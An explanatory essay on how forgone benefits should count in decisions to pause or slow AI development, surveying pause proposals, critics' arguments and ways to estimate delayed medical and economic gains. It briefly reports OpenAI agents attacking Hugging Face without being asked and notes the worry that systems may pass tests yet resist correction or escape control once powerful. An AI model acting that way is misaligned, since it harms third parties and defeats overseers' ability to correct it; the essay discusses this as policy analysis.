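# Opportunity cost in AI governance: how forgone benefits should enter decisions about slowing or pausing AI development

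## What opportunity cost means and what kinds of pause have been proposed

Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative someone gives up by making a choice. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), the phrase refers to the good the technology would have done by some date if nobody had slowed its development, such as cures or cheaper services. Since 2023, many researchers and campaigners, and lately the heads of some AI companies, have called for slowing or halting development, mainly because they worry that people will lose control of systems more capable than themselves. A successful halt would also hold back the benefits of those systems, so anyone deciding whether to halt development needs a way to count that loss.

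An electrician stays home on a Friday to paint her kitchen, turning down one job that would have paid $300 and another that would have paid $180. The opportunity cost of her Friday is $300, not $480, because she could not have done both jobs. If nobody had wanted an electrician that day, the cost would have been far lower. She never gets a bill for the $300, so it is easier to forget than the price of the paint.

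The opportunity cost of her Friday depends on what she would otherwise have done with it. Likewise, the opportunity cost of an AI pause depends on what would have happened without the pause, which economists call the baseline. If a drug would have reached patients in 2035 with or without better AI, a pause would not make them wait longer for it.

### Benefits that come late and benefits that never come

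In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, recalls that his father died of a disease for which a cure came only a few years later. Slower research would have postponed the benefit for later patients who survived the extra wait, and denied it altogether to those who, like his father, died before the cure came.

Delaying a benefit is itself a loss. Someone who gets a damaged knee restored at 62 instead of 60 has two fewer years of walking on it. Never receiving the benefit is a much larger loss, and a pause causes both kinds. The longer the pause lasts, the more people miss the benefit entirely, and if it never ends, everyone does.

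In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom puts the number of people who die of disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day, which is about 62 million a year. Multiplying this rate by the length of a pause would give the pause's death toll only if AI would have prevented every one of those deaths from the first day. The true toll is some fraction of that product, and nobody knows the fraction in advance.

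### Four quantities for counting the cost

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan considers a case where the hazard of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI, is 1% a month. Over a year the monthly hazards add up to 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe by then is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. This is slightly less than 12% because the catastrophe can happen in a later month only if it has not already happened.

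The same arithmetic applies to one person's death. If a person's yearly risk of dying stays constant, their life expectancy is the inverse of that risk. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die at a rate of roughly 0.0007 a year, and a person who always kept that rate could expect to live 1/0.0007, or about 1,400, more years. Bostrom uses this as his estimate of life expectancy after superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work, assuming it would bring medicine that could stop ageing. Today people have about 40 years left on average. Their risk of dying rises with age, so the inverse rule does not describe anyone now alive, and the 1,400-year estimate depends entirely on the assumption about medicine.

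To account for the quality of life as well as its length, health economists use quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as 1 and a year of illness as a fraction, so ten years at 0.7 come to 7 QALYs. Bostrom extends the scale beyond ordinary good health. In one version of his model, a year of life after superintelligence arrives counts as much as two years today.

A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which later benefits count for less than present ones. At 3%, which Bostrom treats as a medium rate, a benefit worth 100 today is worth about 74 if it comes in ten years. His discount rate reflects only that people may care less about what is further off. It excludes the chance of dying before the benefit arrives, because the hazard rate already includes that chance and it would be counted twice.

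Much of the argument is about deaths because people who die during a delay lose the benefit entirely, while for others a short delay reduces its value only slightly. At a 3% annual discount rate, a one-off benefit that arrives two years late keeps about 94% of its value.

### Calls to stop

A pause, in the strict sense, is a halt to the training of more capable AI systems for a set period or until a stated condition is met. A slowdown delays new capabilities without stopping the work. People on both sides of the debate use "pause" for either, though the benefits lost can differ greatly between the two.

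The best-known early call for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to immediately pause training, for at least six months, on any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Developers and independent experts would use the six months to write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would check.

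The signatories wanted work on existing systems to continue, to make them more accurate and reliable, and did not ask anyone to switch off GPT-4. They looked forward to a long "AI summer" in which society enjoyed what it already had. So the opportunity cost of their pause would have been only the additional good that stronger models could do. An estimate that counts every use of AI as forgone overstates the opportunity cost of any pause that stops only new training.

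Amodei now argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because safety researchers would have had little dangerous behaviour to study. The models of that year could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He thinks this objection no longer applies.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, want far more than a six-month pause. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. By Bostrom's account, they want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. The book's website includes a sample treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which its writers offer as an illustration because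 they are not policymakers and do not claim to know international law well.

A related draft, MIRI's proposed international agreement, would take the decision away from companies and set specific limits. According to its *Summary*, member states would forbid the development of superintelligence, ban training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, the usual measure of the computing that goes into a model), and monitor runs above 10^22. The ceiling for post-training, the further training that a model gets after its main run, would be 10^23.

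Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, although Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after some very long delay. A century's delay would postpone the benefits for humanity as a species, but nearly everyone alive today would lose them entirely. The proposal's opportunity cost therefore differs greatly depending on whether it is measured for the species or for people alive now.

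In 2025, the Future of Life Institute issued a shorter demand, the Statement on Superintelligence, which has over 134,000 signatures. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement sets no end date, so the length of the ban would depend on how quickly these conditions were met, if ever. An appraiser would have to assign probabilities to different lengths before estimating the ban's opportunity cost.

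### Calls to slow down

By mid-2026, people who build AI systems had joined the demand. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies (those that build the most capable models) asked the US government to support international work on technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They were concerned that AI systems might soon take over AI research and that capabilities would then grow faster than anyone could understand or control them.

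The signatories want working tools for slowing AI development. Their statement sets no duration or threshold for a slowdown, and, as The Decoder pointed out in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, it does not call for a stop or a pause. One signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. Building the tools takes money and effort but forgoes hardly any of AI's benefits until somebody uses them.

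Amodei, who had signed in July, went further in September and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to.

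Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic has committed to do without waiting for others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree, with government help, on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei also wants any slowdown to leave the United States and its allies ahead of China, so he supports restrictions on chip sales and protections against model theft (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

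Amodei claims in the essay that the risk would fall greatly if slowing down gained an "extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and if researchers spent that time on safety. He does not set a fixed length for the slowdown. He also believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If slower AI progress delayed medicine by the same amount, his forecast implies that patients would wait up to two years longer for those cures.

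In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: AI's benefits, the danger that authoritarian states would build it first, and his belief that companies can build it safely. He proposed a legal waiting period during which a company could not use a markedly more capable new model to improve the next generation. The period would initially last perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that safety work would be exempt and that Amodei would also let regulators block models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. He did not say what the thresholds should be.

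Anthropic's own first steps were smaller. It adopted a 14-day waiting period and delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

The next day, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), which estimates how much delay these measures would cause. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait, in force from January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model, would push back the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. He estimates a delay of only two or three days from Anthropic's six-week postponement, because the company's research carries on in the meantime. These are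 medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, and he suspects the last one is slightly too low. Even so, the length of an announced delay is a poor guide to how late the benefits will arrive.

Lifland wants to go much further. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then make a serious attempt to negotiate an international slowdown with China, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years. His group has also published four options for governing a company's pace, ranging from a temporary pause to a cap on monthly risk. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), would stop altogether. He had compared Amodei's September plan to a driver near the edge of the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, but after the November essay he changed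 the 50 to 85.

Anyone appraising one of these proposals has to ask what it would delay, and by how long, compared with the baseline. They also have to ask what the delayed benefits are worth and whose benefits count. They need to estimate how much the risk of catastrophe would fall in the meantime, whether that would justify the wait, and whether another form of slowdown could achieve the same safety with less loss of benefits. Finally, they have to consider whether companies and governments would agree to the proposal, and whether anyone could check that they complied.

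## The charge that pause advocates leave out forgone benefits

Critics of AI pauses often complain that pause advocates count the dangers of going ahead and forget what stopping would cost. Set out in steps, the complaint is an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. People should judge a policy by all its expected effects, good and bad.
2. Advanced AI would bring large benefits.
3. A pause would delay those benefits, and some people would die before they came.
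4. The case for a pause leaves out this loss or gives it too little weight.
5. So the case for a pause is incomplete.

Leaving out forgone benefits makes the case for a pause incomplete, but a pause may still be justified. Many critics want to conclude that nobody should pause AI at all. To support that conclusion, they would also have to show that the lost benefits outweigh the safety a pause would provide.

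### How critics have made the case

The R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause*, by Brent Orrell, Adam Thierer and Chris Meserole, replied to the 2023 open letter the week after it appeared. All three had served on a US Chamber of Commerce commission on AI. The commission had learned at the Cleveland Clinic about AI that detects strokes, heart attacks and cancers early, and about possible treatments for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's. They warned that pausing AI "might mean delaying and foregoing these advances". They also expected AI to make energy cheaper, because it was already making nuclear reactors more efficient and could help control fusion reactors.

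These examples fit the 2023 letter badly. Orrell, Thierer and Meserole took it as a call to freeze AI deployment and research, but a hospital that already used AI to read scans could have kept using and improving it. The three also thought that many of the breakthroughs would take years to develop and adopt anyway, so a six-month wait for the next large language model might have delayed few of them. Their argument is stronger against a ban with no end date.

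The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen turned the complaint into a moral accusation. In a June 2023 essay, excerpted by the advertising site Adpulp, he called the development and spread of AI "a moral obligation". In a manifesto that October he went further, claiming that any deceleration of AI "will cost lives" and that letting people die by preventing the AI that would have saved them is "a form of murder" (Fortune, 2023).

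A columnist at Fortune (2023) replied by asking whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen thought about the lives that AI might end. If governments could pause the dangerous systems without slowing medical AI, a pause would cause far fewer deaths than Andreessen supposes.

Matthew Barnett, a writer who favours faster AI development, doubts that anyone can separate dangerous AI systems from beneficial ones. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) responds to a reader who suggested speeding up biological tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while slowing large language models. He argues that general-purpose agents able to do many human jobs would help medicine much more, because new treatments need factories and supply chains as well as discoveries. More spending on medical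 research in 1925, he points out, would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, since the machines depended on industries that did not exist yet, such as large plants for liquefying helium. He thinks general-purpose agents are dangerous for the same reason they are useful, so a pause that stopped the dangerous systems would also stop the most beneficial ones.

Barnett uses the same link to defend his high estimate of the benefits. He argues that nearly every account of how AI could kill everyone assumes extraordinarily capable systems, and that systems that capable should also be able to cure diseases. This is a fair reply to anyone who is sure that AI could kill everyone but doubts that it could cure diseases. But it concerns only what the systems could do. A system able to cure ageing might pursue some other goal, and a cure, unlike an attack, has to pass trials and reach patients.

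Barnett would accept a one-year delay if it cut the probability of human extinction by ten percentage points, but he would refuse a ten-year delay for a cut of one point. With about eight billion people alive, a ten-point cut would save 800 million lives in expectation, and a one-point cut would save 80 million. He estimates that nearly a billion people who might have been saved would die during the decade. That looks high, since about 620 million people would die of all causes in ten years at today's rate, but either number is far above 80 million. He favours acceleration because he thinks the extinction risk is very low and delay would hardly reduce it. He argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer mainly because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong. Someone who expected a year's delay to cut the extinction risk by ten points could accept all his reasoning about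 benefits and still support the delay.

Bostrom disputes the assumption that not building superintelligence is the safe choice. In answer to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he writes that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since everyone now alive will die of something, most of them within a few decades. He compares building superintelligence to bypass surgery for advanced heart disease. Other writers have compared it to Russian roulette, but a person who refuses to play roulette stays healthy. The heart patient who refuses surgery can expect to live for some months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The surgery might kill her at once, but it could also give her many more years. She might do well to wait for a better surgeon, though not for too long.

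Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly run pause could do more harm than good. AI developers also weigh safety against benefits. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers observe that safety would be easy if it were the only goal, because developers could simply not build AGI. They reject that option because it would give up "massive benefits". Their employer would share in those benefits, which is a reason to check their estimates but does not make their reasoning wrong.

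### What pause advocates have written about benefits

Whether the charge is true depends on the advocate. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter does acknowledge AI's benefits, with the promise that "humanity can enjoy a flourishing future with AI", but it gives no estimate of the benefits forgone by waiting six months.

Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute published *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which included the question of whether a pause would slow progress and let other countries catch up. The institute replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up and that nobody "wins" by launching systems that may be uncontrollable. It still did not address the value of the lost progress.

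In the same document, the institute also suggested that a pause could speed up progress in the long run. In the 1970s, biologists halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms because they feared the hazards. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, scientists and government experts prohibited some experiments and agreed on rules for the rest, and biotechnology went on to make huge advances. This is a single case, and nobody knows how the field would have developed without the halt. The letter's examples of technologies that society has paused include human cloning and changes to genes that children inherit, both of which have been restricted for decades. An appraiser would need a reason to expect an AI pause to end as the one in biology did.

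So the charge is largely fair to the 2023 letter, although a six-month halt to a few training runs would probably have cost little.

It is much less fair to a supporter of PauseAI, a campaign for halting the development of the most powerful systems, who met the objection with a calculation. The supporter compares superintelligence by 2034 with superintelligence in 2100. As a concession to optimists, the supporter puts the chance of a good outcome in 2034 at 50%, and assumes that decades of extra safety research would raise it to 70%. Let a good outcome in 2034 be worth 100. The supporter takes off 1 for the 66-year wait, to cover the billions of people who would die of cancer and old age in the meantime and the other suffering that AI could have prevented. A bad outcome counts for practically nothing, so the expected values are:

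- superintelligence by 2034: 0.5 × 100 = 50
- superintelligence in 2100: 0.7 × 99 = 69.3

Waiting wins easily, but the supporter is too confident that no reasonable choice of numbers would change the result. If waiting reduced the value of a good future by 29 instead of 1, the value of waiting would fall to 0.7 × 71, or 49.7, and going ahead would win. The loss is only 1 because the supporter values a good future at the output of a trillion present-day Earths. Most adults alive today will be dead by 2100, and waiting would deprive them of nearly everything that superintelligence had to offer.

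The gain in safety matters just as much. If the chance of a good outcome stayed at 50% after the extra decades, waiting would be worth 49.5 and going ahead would be worth 50. So someone who shares Barnett's doubts about delay could accept the supporter's framework and still oppose waiting.

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and their co-authors also judge that caution would sacrifice little. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), they argue that being unprepared would lead to far greater losses than preparing too early. They give no figures for either, and preparing would sacrifice much less than halting development. A government could fund safety research and train inspectors without delaying any model. Their claim may well be true of such preparation, but it does not show that a long pause would sacrifice little.

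Yudkowsky and Soares have another reason to think that their ban would forgo little. If superintelligence would kill everyone, as they argue, nobody would be alive to benefit from any cures it found. If the chance of catastrophe were 95%, the expected benefits would be one-twentieth of what they would be if success were certain. Critics who don't discount the benefits in this way therefore overstate what a ban would forgo. Yudkowsky and Soares would still have to count what weaker AI systems could have done in the years before superintelligence, because a ban as broad as theirs would stop many of those systems too.

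Some advocates object to weighing benefits against risks at all. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors say that the potential benefits of AI could justify the risks if the risks were negligible, for example a chance of extinction below 0.001% per century, and that developers should go slowly until they are. Under this rule, larger benefits would not justify larger risks. They argue that extinction calls for far more caution than ordinary dangers because it is permanent.

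The limit is very strict. A 0.001% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80,000 expected deaths, and about twice that many people die every day. If AI could prevent even a small share of those daily deaths, spending a year reducing the risk from ten times the limit to the limit would lead to far more deaths among people alive today than it prevented. To defend such a strict limit, supporters must give great weight to future generations or hold that nobody may impose such a risk on others, whatever the benefits.

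Hendrycks and his co-authors do appeal to future generations, and they compare the loss from delay with the risk of extinction. Some enthusiasts for rapid development say that humanity loses access to another galaxy with each year of delay. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that humanity could lose the whole cosmos through extinction, so even someone who cares only about galaxies should bring the risk down first.

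The charge that pause advocates leave out forgone benefits is therefore wrong about several prominent ones. A critic can still object that these advocates give the benefits too little weight, but has to show which of their numbers or moral assumptions is mistaken.

### Whether delaying a cure harms anyone

When Andreessen speaks of murder, he assumes that holding back a cure harms the patient. Readers of Bostrom's paper debated a milder version of this claim online. One wrote that pausing AI would probably cause "grave harm" to billions of living people by delaying medical progress. This reader argued that if someone delayed a cancer cure until it was too late, the reader would be dead, and calling the cure a "foregone benefit" would make no difference.

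An opponent answered that a cancer patient can sue the factory whose chemicals caused the tumour, but nobody sues the scientist who retired a year before she would have discovered the cure, or the agency that refused her a grant. The patient may be angry with the scientist and the agency, but in the opponent's view neither harmed the patient.

The first reader thought this left out the use of force. A gunman who stops a surgeon from operating harms the patient, and a government that forbids companies to build AI is more like the gunman than the retired scientist. The opponent agreed that the gunman harms the patient but denied that force is the reason. A surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation also harms the patient, without using force on anyone. Someone who forces a scientist to retire harms the scientist, but the patients she might have cured have no claim against that person.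 The opponent argued that people have no right to the results of scientists' work unless the public has already paid for it.

The first reader cared whether the patients' deaths were a harm worth trying to prevent, and did not see why it mattered whether the patients could sue. The opponent then conceded that a patient who dies has suffered a harm, but blamed the disease for it. The opponent still objected to saying that a pause would "cause" harm, because people demand a stronger justification for harming others than for failing to help them. Calling a pause harmful therefore holds its supporters to a higher standard before the argument has begun. Describing the lost lives as a cost of the pause avoids this problem, and the opponent noted that Bostrom is careful to write of costs.

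The distinction between harming and failing to help also creates difficulties for AI developers. Another participant pointed out that the cancer example works only if making the cure does not endanger other people, which is what the two sides of the AI debate disagree about. Bostrom's heart patient risks her own life and can refuse the operation, whereas a company that builds superintelligence puts everyone at risk, including people who would refuse if asked. If its system killed them, the company would have caused their deaths, while a government that delayed a cure would, on the opponent's view, have failed to prevent some deaths. The reader who had spoken of grave harm admitted that the case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low.

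Consent alone can't decide whether to pause, because people who die waiting for a cure may not have agreed to the pause either. But people who reject the gamble want others not to endanger them, while the patients want others to be free to develop something that might save them. Someone who thinks the first claim is stronger will need less evidence of danger before supporting a pause.

Suppose, for illustration, that a one-year pause would delay medicines that would have saved ten million lives. If every death counts equally, the pause breaks even when it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by 0.125 percentage points, since 0.125% of eight billion is ten million. Someone who thinks causing a death is twice as bad as failing to prevent one, and that the pause only fails to prevent deaths, would require half that reduction, about 0.06 points. If they think the pause causes the ten million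 deaths, the threshold returns to 0.125. The moral dispute changes the threshold by a factor of two here, but people disagree far more than that about how much a year's delay would reduce the risk.

### Unseen losses and the comparison with drug approval

Drug approval is the most familiar example of why people overlook forgone benefits. When a regulator approves a dangerous drug, doctors can identify the victims and journalists can interview them, but nobody can identify the people harmed when a good drug is approved too slowly. Suppose a new heart drug would save 1,000 lives a year, and the regulator spends an unnecessary extra year studying it. A thousand more people die, and their doctors record heart disease as the cause. No family can know that the drug would have saved their relative. An official who fears blame therefore has good reason to ask for too much evidence.

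The victims of an AI pause would be even harder to see. Trial results for the heart drug allow someone to estimate the lives lost, but nobody can do that for an undiscovered treatment. Bostrom adds that the people who decide when to launch superintelligence may seldom be very old or very sick, so they can wait. When the postponed date arrives, other healthy people may have replaced them and have their own reasons for delay.

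However, hidden losses are not always larger than visible ones. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat quantified the trade-off for the US Food and Drug Administration. By convention, a drug trial allows a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will pass by luck. A stricter limit keeps out more ineffective drugs, but in a trial of the same size it also rejects more effective ones. The researchers looked for the limit that would minimize expected harm to patients, weighing the side effects of an ineffective drug against the harm the disease does to patients who go without an effective one.

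The best limit for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few effective treatments, was roughly 25%, ten times the conventional limit. For prostate cancer, which kills a much smaller share of its patients, it was a little over 1%. The conventional limit was therefore far too cautious for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer.

The right amount of caution depends on what happens to people who go untreated, and Bostrom's surgery comparison rests on the same idea. Everyone now alive has a condition that will eventually kill them, which is a reason to accept more risk. Humanity as a whole is not dying, because new people are born, and it might survive for a very long time without superintelligence. Someone concerned with the species may therefore want a far stricter limit than the one for prostate cancer.

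The comparison with drugs also fails in several respects. Hendrycks and his co-authors point out that the risks of a new drug are local, while those of AI are global. A bad drug hurts the people who take it, and these are mostly the people a good one would have helped. Patients can also read the warnings and decline a drug, but nobody could decline the risks of a superintelligence that escaped human control.

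Drug regulators also have better evidence. Companies test a drug on volunteers before they sell it, and researchers can look back on thousands of earlier drugs to see how often such tests are wrong. AI companies test their models too, but no one has released a superintelligence, so researchers have no past cases to show how often those tests would be wrong about one. A system might behave well in a test but differently once it had the power to resist correction.

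A regulator can withdraw a drug that proves dangerous and prevent further harm, but nobody could withdraw an AI system that had killed everyone or taken permanent control. Governments could lift a pause that had gone on too long, although this would not bring back the people who had died waiting for AI's benefits.

Finally, the official in the drug example takes the blame for approving too much and gets little credit for approving more, which may make drug approval too slow. In the United States, AI companies have mostly decided for themselves when to release their models, and their incentives favor moving faster. They earn money from releases, so they have good reason to notice the benefits of going ahead, while much of the harm from any catastrophe would fall on people outside the company.

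## Estimating what a pause would delay and what that is worth

Suppose governments halt the training of new frontier models for one year and change nothing else. An appraiser estimating the net loss has to know which benefits depend on models not yet trained, how much later each benefit would come, and how much health and output would be lost to that delay. The appraiser then subtracts the harms that would also come later.

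### What existing models would still provide

During a pause in AI development, people could keep using existing models, and firms that had never used AI could still adopt it. AI companies could also use chips set aside for training to serve more customers. The forgone benefit is therefore only the difference between this world and the baseline, in which newer models keep arriving. Counting everything AI does for the economy would overstate the loss, because it would include gains that existing models already provide.

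The baseline also includes delays that would happen anyway. Anthropic has already moved the main training run of its next model from November to January. A one-year halt starting in November would delay that run until the following November, about ten months later than the baseline rather than twelve.

Many businesses make little or no use of the AI models already available. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 19.8% of US firms were using AI in early May 2026. The rate was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees and about 14% in retail. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper from the Bureau, reports that 18% of firms used AI in the months around the end of 2025. Because large firms use AI more, those firms employed 32% of workers. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business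 functions, most often sales and marketing.

Other surveys give much higher numbers because their questions and respondents differ. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, puts the share of individuals using generative AI for work at about 41% in November 2025. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers a Goldman Sachs survey in which 86% of small businesses used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. These businesses had all been through the bank's own training programme, so they are probably not typical. Even the Census figures are hard to compare over time, because the question changed in November 2025 from AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Some of the apparent growth may come from the new wording.

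Firms can also use AI without gaining much from it. Researchers asked executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia how AI had affected their firms between 2023 and 2025. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) reports that 69% of the firms used AI but 89% had seen no effect on productivity. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, though 60% of firms expected no effect.

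Some economists think productivity gains from AI have started to appear in national statistics. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford estimates that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its ten-year average. He thinks transformative technologies raise productivity late, after firms have spent heavily on adapting to them. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* notes that he co-founded an AI consulting firm. Imas at first saw no sign of AI in the national figures, but he changed his mind in March 2026 after an upward revision, as he explains in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* If they are right, existing models are already raising output and would continue to during a pause.

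The benefits a pause would forgo depend partly on why firms don't use AI more. An accounting firm that has never trained its staff to use AI could start next month with today's models, even during a pause. A law firm that tried those models and found too many mistakes is waiting for better ones, and a pause would make it wait longer. Adoption rates don't distinguish between these two firms. The Census Bureau has begun to ask businesses why they are not using AI, and their answers would be more useful for estimating what a pause would delay than another adoption rate.

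AI has gone furthest in software, and even there much of the gain never reaches users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many present-day developers who seem not to use AI use it privately. With the full set of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers made 180% more commits, which are saved batches of changes. But they worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that people can install. Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps had risen across four large app marketplaces, but people's total use of new apps had not.

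They attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks, since somebody still has to review the code and get the product launched. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and 0.25 means that neither is much use without the other. To see what it implies, suppose releases depend equally on code C and human review R, and both start at 1. The standard formula is then:

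releases = (0.5 × C^(−3) + 0.5 × R^(−3))^(−1/3)

If AI doubles the code and people review no more than before, releases rise by 21%. With unlimited code and the same amount of review, releases rise by 26%. The equal weights are only for illustration, but with any weights there is a limit to what extra code can add.

Delaying a model that only writes code faster would therefore forgo very little benefit, but delaying one that could reliably do the reviewing would forgo far more, because that model would relieve the bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues could not observe software that companies write for their own use, and they warn that their estimates may not hold in other fields.

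### How much later the benefits would arrive

A one-year pause can delay a new drug by a full year, even though the drug must also go through years of clinical trials. Suppose scientists need a better model to find the drug, and trials then take eight years. If the pause delays the model by a year, the trials start and finish a year late. Patients still get the drug a year later than they would have, but that loss comes eight years further in the future than it would without trials.

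However, a pause cannot delay a drug by more than the time AI would have saved. Suppose scientists would take four years to find a drug without better AI and about five months with it. Trials and approval take eight years either way, so better AI brings the drug forward by about 3.6 years. A one-year pause delays the drug by one year, but a six-year pause delays it by only about 3.6 years, because scientists will have found it in year four without better AI. In this simple case, the delay is the length of the pause or the time AI would have saved, whichever is shorter.

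AI will save only limited time if it cannot speed up the slow steps. In *Confronting and Overcoming the Risks of Powerful AI*, Amodei defines powerful AI partly by its ability to work at 10 to 100 times human speed, but he adds that the physical world may slow it down. For example, a system could design a thousand molecules in an afternoon and still have to wait months to see whether one of them shrinks a tumour.

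So far, the evidence that AI improves drug development is strongest for the early steps. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found that 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules passed phase I trials, which mainly test safety. The historical average is well below that. About 40% passed phase II, where researchers look for signs that a drug works. That is roughly the usual rate, though few of the drugs had reached that phase. Insilico Medicine used AI to develop one that did, a treatment for a lung-scarring disease. In a 71-patient trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, patients on the highest dose gained lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost some. The trial was too small and too short to show that the drug extends lives. Such drugs have come mostly from specialised tools, which a halt to frontier training could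 exempt.

A pause delays a benefit by less than the length of the pause when something else is also holding the benefit up. If a company can't offer a new AI service widely until a power station opens in 2029, it may be able to train the model a year late and still launch on schedule. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists named energy, chips and the time needed to build data centres among the limits. They also pointed out that electrification and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Builders could keep working on power stations during a halt to training. Researchers might also save up methods and chips, an overhang that would let them catch up quickly after the halt.

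The delay can also be longer than the pause. Investors might cancel data centres, research teams might break up, and governments might extend a halt that was meant to last a year. Where models help build their successors, a delay at one step holds back all the later ones. Lifland, for example, expects a repeated wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the automation of most white-collar work by more than the wait. An appraiser therefore needs a separate estimate of the delay for each kind of benefit.

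### Valuing the delay in health

Bostrom's 170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year, are only a ceiling on the toll of a delay. A better estimate is:

deaths due to the pause = 62 million × share of deaths AI would prevent × delay in years

If medical advances from AI would prevent 10% of deaths and the pause delays them by a year, 6.2 million more people die. If they would prevent 1% and the delay is six months, 310,000 more die.

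Counting all deaths inflates these estimates more than any other error. Even a cure for ageing would not stop car crashes, murders or wars, and Bostrom notes that such external causes account for most deaths among people in their early twenties in rich countries. Many people in poor countries die of illnesses that doctors already know how to treat, and new drugs would do little for villages that have no clinic to give out existing ones.

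A delay causes as many deaths when a treatment spreads gradually as when it reaches everyone at once, but over more years. Suppose a treatment would save one million people in its first year, two million in its second and three million every year after that. If it comes a year late, it saves nobody in the first year, one million people in the second, two million in the third and three million a year from then on. A million more people die in each of the first three years, for a total of three million, which is the number the treatment saves in one year once it has fully spread. The share in the formula should therefore be the share of deaths AI would prevent once its medicine had fully spread.

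Counting deaths still leaves out how long the survivors would live. A man saved from a heart attack at 85 may die of cancer at 87, while a child saved from malaria may live another 70 years. Economists therefore try to value the added years, usually by asking what people would pay for a lower risk of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $900 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $9 million to prevent, on average, one death.

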